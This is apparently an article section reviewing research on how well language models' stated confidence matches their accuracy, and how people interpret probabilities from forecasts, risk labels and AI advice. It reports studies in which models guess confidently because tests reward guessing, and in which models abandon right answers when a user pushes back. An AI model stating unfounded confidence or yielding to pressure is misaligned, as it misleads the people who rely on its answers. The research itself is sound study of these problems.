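Three studies suggest that smaller models often contain the information needed to state their confidence more accurately. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) examined models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the direction in which a model's internal numbers shift when an answer is likely to be right with the direction in which they shift when stated confidence is high. The cosine between the two directions, which would be 1 if they were the same and 0 if they were unrelated, was below 0.04.

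The results were worse when the model gave its answer and rating together. A second measure of the cosine reached +0.26 when the model only gave a rating, but fell as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem in the same response. The researchers reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven by reading the internal signal for accuracy and adjusting the stated confidence to match. Stated confidence can still be informative despite the near-zero cosine, which came from models rating their chances without answering. When Gemma 3 27B rated answers it had already given, its ratings had an AUC of 0.71.

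In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced inflated confidence to particular components of two models with 3 billion parameters. They replaced confident wrong answers with the right ones, leaving the rest of the text unchanged, and used the cases where the model became less confident to find the components responsible. Cutting 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in each model removed about three quarters of its internal preference for high confidence figures over low ones.

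They then damped the most important components and measured the expected calibration error, which is the gap between average stated confidence and the share of right answers, averaged across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. In one model the error fell from 0.57 to 0.06. Stronger damping reduced it to 0.02 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161, probably because stated confidence matched accuracy better on average but separated right from wrong answers less well. A check on a 7-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

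The third study, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), used a model with 8 billion parameters that forecasts news events. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right 44% of the time. A probe ranked the forecasts almost exactly as well as the stated confidence did, with half the calibration error. A calibration map like the one described for Turnitin might have worked just as well here, since it would only have to turn 93% into 70%, 75% into 44%, and so on.

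Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on the leading commercial models, whose internals are secret.

### Long reasoning and long conversations

Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer, which might give them more chances to express doubt. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the wording of these steps matches the model's internal confidence, using seven models with 7 to 671 billion parameters. Another language model rated how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1.

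QwQ-32B's wording changed much less than its accuracy. It got 87% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems right, and the wording of its steps had an average decisiveness rating of 0.75. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, it got 11% right, but the rating fell only to 0.55. The ratings don't estimate whether the final answer is right, though a reader could easily read them that way.

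Gani and colleagues found that training a model to reason did not by itself make its wording reflect its internal confidence more faithfully, and neither did most of the prompts that had helped ordinary models. It was also unclear which measure of internal confidence the wording should match, because the measures disagreed. On the expert questions, QwQ-32B's internal confidence was 0.82 when measured from its hidden numbers, 0.61 from its token probabilities and 0.70 from how often repeated attempts agreed.

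A model's stated confidence can also become less reliable when somebody argues with it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked three models factual questions and then sent a message urging them to change their answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the calibration error of stated confidence on trivia questions rose from 22% to 42%. The error rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. The researchers also measured confidence using token probabilities. In 24% of the conversations where Llama's confidence rose by this measure, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

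All three models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may be harder to talk out of a right answer. Still, an applicant who persuades a chatbot to reverse its verdict and sees its stated confidence rise shouldn't assume the new verdict is better founded.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives no credit for blank answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits doubt. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists widely used tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. It adds that the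 people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones.

Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing tests are scored. If, for example, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost three and declining earned zero, a guess with a chance p of being right would earn p − 3(1 − p) on average. That is positive only if p is above 75%, so a model would score better by declining when p is below that.

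Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures guessing with a factual knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model did not answer correctly, the firm counts how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. It reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were running at maximum effort.

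The firm calls this the "hallucination rate", which is easy to mistake for the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest. That is 59 wrong answers, or 6% of all its answers. Another model answers 500 correctly and gives wrong answers to only 11% of the rest. That is 55 wrong answers, or 10% of all its answers. The second model declines far more often when it would be wrong, but an answer from the first is more likely to be right. The rate also doesn't take stated confidence into account, so it can't show whether a model's "90%" is calibrated.

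### Training models to state better figures

Developers can build a proper scoring rule into training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe a method that gives each response the reward

R = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A model with a chance p of being right does best by stating p, which earns it p² on average. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 if the model states 10%, but −0.8 if it states 100%. The model can still guess, but it has a reason to label the guess as one.

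In practice, this kind of training works only partly. The model tries out responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn high rewards. Wang and colleagues found that three untrained models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, so training could rarely reward the low figures that would have been right for hard questions. Training one of these models improved its calibration but not its ranking power. The trained model's success rate was 39% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

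To fix this, they first show the model examples with a wide range of confidence figures. They have it attempt each question 50 times and calculate its success rate on that question. Each right attempt is given a confidence halfway between that rate and 100%, and each wrong attempt one halfway between that rate and 0%. If 30 of the 50 attempts are right, the right ones get 80% and the wrong ones 30%. This improved both calibration and ranking power when combined with five existing training methods, though only in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

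Cacioli's attempt to train Gemma 3 4B shows how much the training examples matter. The first version used only questions that the model usually got right, so nearly all the examples had high confidence, and the AUC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. Adding the other questions raised the AUC to 0.77. But the model then almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence. Its answers at 95% were right 77% of the time, and its overall accuracy dropped from 57% to 50%.

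Training worked better in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), where it reduced calibration error from 0.38 to 0.05 while accuracy stayed at about 35%. The Brier score fell from 0.50 to 0.17. The model would have scored 0.23 by always stating its own accuracy as its confidence, so the training did more than lower its stated confidence on every answer.

### From quiz questions to people

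All these tests except the news forecasts use questions with an answer key. As models get better at such questions, high confidence becomes accurate almost automatically, because a model that is right 95% of the time can state 95% confidence every time and be calibrated. The same isn't true of predictions about people, because the recorded facts about a person rarely determine what will happen. For one of the lender's 300 applicants with a 20% risk of default, even the most capable model's best answer to "will she repay?" is "yes, 80% confident".

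In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested 17 models on this kind of question. For each of 160,000 people in US census data, they gave the models ten facts, such as age and occupation, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. In one version they read the confidence from the token probabilities of a multiple-choice answer, and in the other they asked the model to state a probability.

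| | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, multiple choice | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked for a probability | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 70B (chat version), asked for a probability | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| XGBoost, a stronger statistical method | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The two statistical methods were trained on 1.5 million people with known incomes, while the language models were given no such examples. The language models still ranked people better than logistic regression, but most of them were badly calibrated. Chat training had pushed their multiple-choice probabilities towards 0 and 1. This does little harm on a quiz with definite answers, but it overstates the certainty of predictions about people whose incomes can't be determined from the available facts. Asking the models to state a probability as a number mostly reduced the problem, whereas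 in Cacioli's trivia test, asking for a number gave the worst results.

GPT-4o mini did well on income, but when Cruz and colleagues tried four other questions, such as whether somebody had moved house, a different model was best calibrated on each. One model also gave Black people scores 0.17 lower on average than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income, though most of the models showed no such striking gap.

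*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets, in areas including medicine and finance. GPT-4o mini had a median calibration error of 0.24. Within a given task, it often scored everyone too high or everyone too low, even when its scores ranked people well.

A model's performance on one task was also a poor predictor of its performance on another. Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's AUC was between collections of data, and the rest was between tasks within the same collection. A hospital that found the model good at predicting one outcome for its patients could not assume it would be good at predicting another. The models' own predictions of how well they would do at a task were relatively unreliable too. These models are about two years old, and newer ones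 may be better calibrated, but an institution would still have to check a model's predictions on its own task against real outcomes.

Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the case. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, had four models rate each of 50 invented patients' risk of needing to go to hospital. They then added up to 50 details with little or no medical relevance, such as eye colour or whether the patient liked chocolate. The more details they added, the further GPT-4o mini's scores moved from the originals, however they worded the instructions. The effect was mostly not statistically significant for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study can't show which scores were right, because the patients were invented, but details like these shouldn't affect a patient's score.

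An institution could have a language model write a conventional prediction program instead of judging people directly. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, found that such programs may predict the wrong thing. One of their settings is child welfare, where staff decide whether to investigate a report about a child. Suppose staff stepped in for 80 of 100 similar children, and four of those 80 later came to harm. Of the 20 they left alone, eight did. A program trained on all 100 records would report the overall rate of harm, 12%, and make these children look safe. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the risk without help is 40%, which is the figure staff need to decide whether to step in.

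Zhang and Coston asked 11 models to write programs for child welfare, healthcare and employment. When the instructions did not mention the problem, the five newest models avoided it in 23% of child welfare programs, 2% of healthcare programs and 78% of employment programs. In 57% of the child welfare cases, these models pointed out the problem in their explanation but did not properly fix it in the program. With full instructions about what to predict and how, nearly all the programs were right. The 12% could be perfectly calibrated, so comparing it with the records would not reveal the mistake.

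### What "90% confident" could refer to

The employer's question, whether an applicant is suitable, has no answer key until somebody decides what "suitable" means. *Wrong with Confidence* found that models seldom raise this kind of difficulty themselves. When a question left out what it was about, only 6% of the answers that models attempted began by pointing out the gap or stating an assumption. So the "90%" in "not suitable, 90% confident" could refer to several things, each of which needs a different check:

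| What the 90% could refer to | How the employer could check it |
|---|---|
| The model would give the same answer again. | Run the same CV many times, with reworded instructions and irrelevant details added. |
| The model would stand by its answer. | Show it the answer later and let it choose between sending and withholding it. |
| The applicant lacks a stated requirement, such as a driving licence. | Compare a sample of answers with the applicants' documents. |
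| An experienced recruiter would also reject her. | Have recruiters judge a sample of CVs without seeing the model's answers. |
| She would do badly in the job. | Hire a random sample of applicants, whatever the model's answer, and see how they do. |
| Her chance of doing badly is above the employer's threshold. | Estimate that chance from the same sample, and see how much of its interval is above the threshold. |
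| She is a "90% fit". | Ask the developer how the rating works. No frequency can confirm it, because it isn't a probability. |

For most of these, the employer would collect the answers stated with about 90% confidence and count how many were right in the relevant sense. If the true rate were 90%, the count out of 100 such answers would usually be between 84 and 96.

The same answers can pass one check and fail another. Suppose a model says it is 90% confident in each of a set of job rejections. When the employer runs the applications again, the model repeats 98% of the rejections, so 90% is too low as a measure of consistency. Recruiters agree with 75% of the rejections, so 90% is too high as a forecast of their opinion. When the employer hires the rejected applicants anyway, 40% do badly, so 90% is far too high as a forecast of how they will do in the job.

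The recruiters' agreement is the easiest evidence about suitability to get, but a model could predict their decisions perfectly by copying their prejudices. Job performance is closer to what the employer cares about. But like the lender, an employer that hires only the people the model accepts never sees how the others would have done. It also has to choose a measure, such as a poor rating from a supervisor or leaving within a year, and the model's 90% might be about right for one and badly wrong for the other. And it has to say whether the forecast assumes the training that new staff normally get, because training can change how they perform, just as stepping in can change the risk to a child.

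The applicant can do hardly any of this herself, but she can check whether she meets a stated requirement. For example, if the employer tells her that the model rejected her for lacking a driving licence, she knows whether she has one.

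## How people read a stated probability

A rejected job applicant who hears that an employer's language model was "90% confident" could misunderstand the figure, even if the employer has checked what it refers to. Psychologists have studied such misunderstandings for decades, mainly with weather forecasts, medical tests and reports to courts.

### What people think a 30% chance of rain means

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a forecast means. They offered three answers: it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. The third is the standard meaning. About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did. The Europeans most often chose 30% of the time, and they most often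 rated the correct answer the worst of the three. A few people in New York and Berlin thought the forecast meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain.

The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) describes the same confusion about area and time.

Most people knew that 30% means 3 in 10, but they didn't know what was being counted. This is a simpler version of the reference class problem, because the forecaster has already chosen what to count but hasn't told the public.

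Gigerenzer and colleagues also describe a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many patients thought this meant that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. He meant that three to five of every ten patients had such problems, and patients seemed less anxious once he put it that way.

A loan applicant with a 20% risk of default will probably repay the whole loan. She could make the same mistake, though, and think the lender expects her to miss a fifth of her payments, which would mean she was certain to fall behind.

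Misreading a probability does not always change a person's decision. Survey respondents also said how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% among those who understood the forecast, 54% among those who thought it was about time and 51% among those who thought it was about area. People can learn from years of forecasts when to carry an umbrella, even if they misunderstand the number, but an applicant with one credit score has no such experience.

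### Natural frequencies

As with the flagged essays, how often a positive test result is right depends on the base rate, which makes it harder to work out. Suppose 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer. The scan detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6% of women without cancer. Few people can work out from these percentages how likely a woman with a positive scan is to have cancer.

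*Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* presents the same problem as counts of women. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of them get a positive scan. Another 950 positive scans come from the 9,900 women without cancer. Of the 1,030 women with positive scans, only 80, or about 8%, have cancer. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies.

There is strong evidence that people reason better with natural frequencies than with probabilities. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students solved four Bayesian reasoning problems. On average, 7% of their answers were right when the problems used probabilities and 45% when they used natural frequencies. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* cites a study of 160 gynaecologists, of whom 21% could work out what a positive scan meant from the probabilities. After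 they learned to translate probabilities into natural frequencies, 87% could. It also cites a Cochrane review, a systematic summary of medical research, which concluded that both patients and health professionals understood natural frequencies better.

A university could use natural frequencies with a student whose essay a detector has flagged. In the earlier example, where a tenth of the essays were AI-written, it could say that 9 of the 94 flagged students were innocent, which is much easier to follow than "a 1% false-positive rate". But over half of the medical students' answers were wrong even in this format.

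### What people mean by "likely"

Many reports express a probability as a word instead of a number. In the 1990s Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 studies of how people translate such words into percentages. People broadly agreed on most of the words, but some took "possible" to mean nearly 0% and others nearly 50%.

Definitions do not fully solve the problem. The UN's climate panel defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. In a 2014 study, David Budescu and colleagues tested the panel's phrases on people in 24 countries. Readers typically took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase helped.

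Language models now write and read many of these words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number on 11 expressions and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave nearly the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 37% among people and 51% among models. Models also gave somewhat higher numbers for words such as "unlikely" and "likely".

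The models treated "likely" and "unlikely" more nearly as opposites than people did. If the two words were exact opposites, the probabilities assigned to them would add up to 100%. The human averages add up to 85% and the models' to about 96%.

These comparisons use averages, but only one person reads each letter. If a model writes that an applicant is "unlikely" to repay, she may take this to mean a much higher or lower chance than the average person would, and she would find nothing in the letter to correct that reading.

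Translating words back into numbers can also introduce bias. Belem and others, cited by Petridis and colleagues, found that models give the same word a higher number when it is attached to a statement they judge to be true. If a caseworker asked a model to convert a colleague's "possible" into a percentage, the answer might partly reflect the model's own assessment of the case.

### Labels such as "high risk"

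Courts and prisons often use risk labels. According to *The case against categorical risk estimates*, judges and practitioners prefer these labels to numbers, and some of the most common assessment tools require them, but there is no consensus on what level of risk counts as "high". *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* adds that two tools for the same purpose may put the same person in different categories, and that professionals can interpret the same label very differently.

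People can judge someone as more dangerous when they see a risk label than when they see the underlying rate. *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* reports a study in which lay people read about an offender who scored either 1 or 6 on the Static-99R, a tool for estimating the risk that a man convicted of a sexual offence will commit another. Each reader saw the result as a risk label, a reoffending rate, or a risk relative to other offenders. Only those who saw labels rated the high scorer as riskier than the low scorer, and they rated the high scorer as notably riskier than the other readers did.

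A man with a score of 6 would have reason to want the rate in his file instead of a label, though defenders of labels could argue that labels at least got readers to notice the difference between the two scores. Readers also tended to see a low score as unimportant and hard to understand, so a low score may help a person less than a high one harms him.

Professionals add their own interpretations. McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, gave 309 American court staff, mostly probation officers, an invented case about a 15-year-old boy's first arrest, for simple assault. The case described his risk as low, moderate, high or very high. The staff estimated how likely he was to reoffend within a year and how likely they were to order or recommend placing him away from home.

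The officials' estimates of the boy's risk rose with the risk label, and those with higher estimates were more willing to send him away. But the label itself had no simple, significant effect on that decision, which depended more on the probability each official had in mind. Some officials may hardly have noticed the label. The researchers excluded another 221 people who failed checks on the basic facts of the case, including 123 who failed the question about his risk level. McPhee and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which judges, probation officers and jurors overestimated risks.

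Giving a range instead of a single probability may make little difference to how people judge a risk. *Risk Perception and Risk Communication* describes an experiment with 298 American judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers, who saw either one probability (30%, 40% or 50%) or a range. According to an account of the study by Ashley Rodriguez, the format did not affect how they appraised the risk. Giving a range is more honest when the data are thin, but a defendant can't count on a wide one to make a judge more cautious.

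Another proposal is to give labels the same meaning everywhere. Blais, Babchishin and Hanson (2021), in *Improving Our Risk Communication*, tested a system of five standard risk levels on one tool, using data on 2,390 people, and found that the tool's scores corresponded reasonably well to four of the levels. Standard levels would help when tools disagree. An official would still have to learn how many people at each level reoffend, and might go on guessing.

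### Experiments with people who use AI advice

The participants in the following experiments used AI advice, as a loan officer might, but were not the people the decisions were about. The results matter to a loan applicant mainly because a system's stated confidence can influence the officer even if the applicant never sees it.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans language models' answers to exam or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations, with no confidence figure, were hardly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about correctness that the explanations did not convey.

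The other participants saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and they adjusted their estimates to match. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text did not help them spot mistakes. A rejected applicant might likewise think that a long, fluent explanation is better supported than a brief one.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the opening phrase happened to match the model's token probabilities. People's estimates in these cases were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers selected these cases from existing data rather than running a new experiment, and the models are now old. But the result suggests that people can make good use of verbal confidence when it is accurate.

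A later experiment, *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), appears to show how much the accuracy of stated confidence matters. In it, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles. After each answer, they saw a suggestion from a simulated AI system with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The suggestions were right half the time. The share of correct answers rose by 20 percentage points when the confidence was "calibrated" and by only 2 points when it was "miscalibrated".

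However, the study used these words unusually. It called a suggestion calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated otherwise. Even a system that is calibrated in the usual sense makes some confident mistakes, all of which the study would count as miscalibrated. The gap between 20 points and 2 therefore comes from comparing confidence that was always high for right suggestions and low for wrong ones with confidence that was always the reverse. No real system is at either extreme, so recalibrating one would probably help its users much less.

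The participants also rated suggestions as more useful when the system was confident. On a scale from 1 to 4, high-confidence suggestions averaged 2.48 and low-confidence ones 1.87. The gap between calibrated and miscalibrated suggestions was much smaller, with averages of 2.21 and 2.09.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, used a more realistic kind of miscalibration. In their first experiment, 126 people guessed which city a photograph showed and then saw an AI system's suggestion, with its confidence as a percentage. The system was right 70% of the time in every group, but its stated confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in a third.

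| Average stated confidence | Suggestions that participants adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (about right) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Only 29% of the group with the underconfident system and 26% of the group with the overconfident one identified the problem, less than the third expected from guessing among the three possible descriptions. This isn't surprising, because nobody told them which suggestions had been right. Even with that information, a person would need roughly 80 answers to reliably tell a system that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time, and a decision subject usually sees only one answer.

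In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers gave participants feedback and told them whether the system was over- or underconfident. About three quarters then recognised the problem, but they trusted the system's suggestions less in general, rejected more of the good ones, and ended up no more accurate overall. Ideally they would have kept using the scores after subtracting or adding 10 points. A warning that a score is unreliable may therefore lead an adviser to ignore the score when she should adjust it.

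People can make fewer mistakes when an AI system hedges some of its answers. In a 2024 experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions. Most had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For some participants, half of its answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". These participants agreed with the system 74.8% of the time and answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.9% and 63.9% for people who saw only unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People without AI help did at least as well as any other group, answering 74.2% correctly.

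The hedges were unrelated to whether the system was right, so they gave people no information about which answers to doubt. They probably helped because the system was so unreliable that any extra doubt was useful. A first-person hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the system was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the system was right. If these rough estimates held for other systems, random hedges would improve people's overall accuracy only if the system was right less than about 74% of the time, and would reduce it if the system was right more often.

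Adding probabilities also doesn't always improve decisions. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, with visual puzzles and with logic questions from the American law school admission test. People who saw the system's probability for each possible answer did not do significantly better on the puzzles than people who saw only its chosen answer. On the logic questions, those who saw probabilities got 47% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer and 72.5% for those who also saw an explanation written by a language model. With just 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from probabilities. An explanation may be more useful than a number when the reader can check its reasoning, as with a logic question, but a loan officer can't check a prediction about the future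 in the same way.

Clinicians may respond very little to a system's certainty. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians saw how certain a system was about images of skin marks. Their average confidence in their own diagnoses was 7.82 when the system was confident and 7.69 when it was not.

### Experiments with people whom a system judges

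There is much less research on decision subjects. For *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models*, Gemalmaz and Yin (2024) ran three online experiments with 368, 713 and 416 people. Each participant played a small-business owner applying for loans from a bank that used an AI model. An application cost 50 coins and an approved loan brought in 100. Participants could apply up to ten times, pay to try to improve their credit score first, or stop.

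In the first experiment, the fair model approved between 15% and 85% of applications, depending on the credit score. The unfair model's approval rate was always 20 percentage points lower for one group than for the other. After each round, participants saw a summary of the decisions for both groups. People in the disadvantaged group considered the unfair model less fair, but they applied just as often and tried just as hard to improve their scores. The results were similar when the groups were men and women. A bank therefore can't conclude from steady applications that its customers think they are treated fairly.

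Participants did not see their chance of approval, although it would have helped them. Applying was worthwhile on average only if that chance was above 50%. With the fair model, someone with a credit score between 500 and 550 had a 43% chance and would lose an average of 7 coins per application. Repeating the experiment but telling half the participants their chances would directly test whether a calibrated number helps people decide whether to apply.

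Gemalmaz and Yin also cite a 2023 study by Yurrita and colleagues in which people received a single loan decision. Explanations and the opportunity to contest the decision affected how fair people thought it was, while human oversight had little effect. This fits the view that people want grounds for challenging a decision, though the finding is about perceived fairness and doesn't show whether the decision was fair.

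A prediction can also change what people do. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this on 1,305 people with a game based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI system has predicted that the player will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that she will take both. The player chooses after the prediction is made, without knowing what it is. Whatever is in Box B, taking both boxes earns a dollar more than taking only Box B.

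In the largest study, 15% of players gave up the guaranteed dollar when a random process had filled Box B, but more than 40% did when they wrongly believed an AI system had predicted their choice. Across the first two studies, mentioning an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.4.

Philosophers disagree about whether taking only Box B is a mistake. If a player treats her choice as evidence of what the system predicted, and thinks the system is right with probability a, she expects 3a dollars from taking Box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − a) dollars from taking both. Box B alone is better only if a is above two thirds. Players on average put the system's accuracy at about 62%, and those who took one box did not rate it significantly more accurate than those who took both. So even by this reasoning, many of those who took one box probably gave the system's prediction more weight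 than their own estimates justified.

In another study, people read stories about choices, such as one in a job interview. They made the choice equivalent to taking only Box B in 27% of cases when an AI system had predicted their behaviour, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when nobody had. The effect is therefore not unique to AI.

Naito and Shirado also had people play five rounds with feedback. For one group, the supposed system always predicted that they would take both boxes, and over time more of them did. The researchers call this self-fulfilling, and it was also a sensible response to finding Box B empty every time. But the prediction became more accurate even though the system had learned nothing, much as a lender's low opinion of a group might seem confirmed if the group's creditworthy members stopped applying.

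None of these players saw a probability, so the experiments can't show how someone would react to "a 20% risk of default". But they do raise a problem for calibration, because if hearing a prediction changes what people do, a score calibrated for people who never saw it may be wrong for people who did. The change could also be for the better, as when student borrowers who looked up their credit scores made fewer late payments.

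### What patients want to know

A randomised trial with surgical patients tested something closer to telling people how uncertain an AI result is. In *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, staff used a structured conversation to explain to some patients that AI-related information may be general, probabilistic or uncertain, and that professionals remain responsible for interpreting it. Other patients had a different supportive conversation. The first group felt much less uncertain about AI-related information, by about 2.5 standard deviations, and trusted the clinical team more.

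That is a very large effect for a conversation, perhaps partly because the patients were rating their uncertainty about what staff had just explained to them. The result suggests that admitting uncertainty need not alarm patients if somebody explains who is responsible. It does not show whether they could interpret a particular risk figure.

Patients also differ in how much they want to know. One man in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared AI to a plumber's tools, which he wouldn't ask about. Another wanted to know whether AI had influenced his doctor's opinion. Clinicians disagreed too in *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, a study of software that screens for a weak heart. Some doubted that patients could cope with results that arrived automatically, while others thought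 it was no different from a routine blood test.

### Which ways of stating a probability help

Natural frequencies have the best evidence, at least for helping people work out what a test result means. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article on explaining the risk of broken bones, recommends statements such as "X out of 100 people like you" because they are easier to understand than percentages and name a group. It also recommends icon arrays, pictures of 100 figures with some coloured in, which help even people who have great difficulty with numbers.

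"People like you" is still vague, because a loan applicant is like many different people. Gigerenzer and colleagues would have forecasters name the group and list what the number does not cover. Their model forecast explains that 30% does not refer to how long, where or how much it will rain, and that some rain falls on 3 of every 10 occasions when meteorologists make this prediction. For the applicant with a score of 20%, a lender with the necessary data could write:

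- Of every 100 applicants with your score, about 20 would default and 80 would repay.
- The score is based on your payment history and current debts. It does not take your savings or your job contract into account.
- The 20% is not the share of payments we expect you to miss, and it is not your chance of winning an appeal.

The evidence for the second and third sentences is weaker. Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed their wording after the survey and did not test it. Some Italian websites already explained what a chance of rain does not mean. Most people surveyed in Milan still misunderstood it, though few of them may have read the explanations.

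It is also unclear how much a better format changes what people do. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on health risks, found much stronger evidence that formats affect how people perceive a probability than that they affect behaviour. Evidence about which formats patients prefer was weak. There is even less research on how AI systems express confidence. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found only three studies on the subject, with an average of 151 participants.

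Ancker and colleagues also found that people perceive the same probability differently depending on whether it describes a gain or a loss. A lender could therefore make a refusal seem more reasonable by mentioning only the 20 applicants who would default, or less reasonable by mentioning only the 80 who would repay. The first sentence of the letter gives both numbers for that reason.
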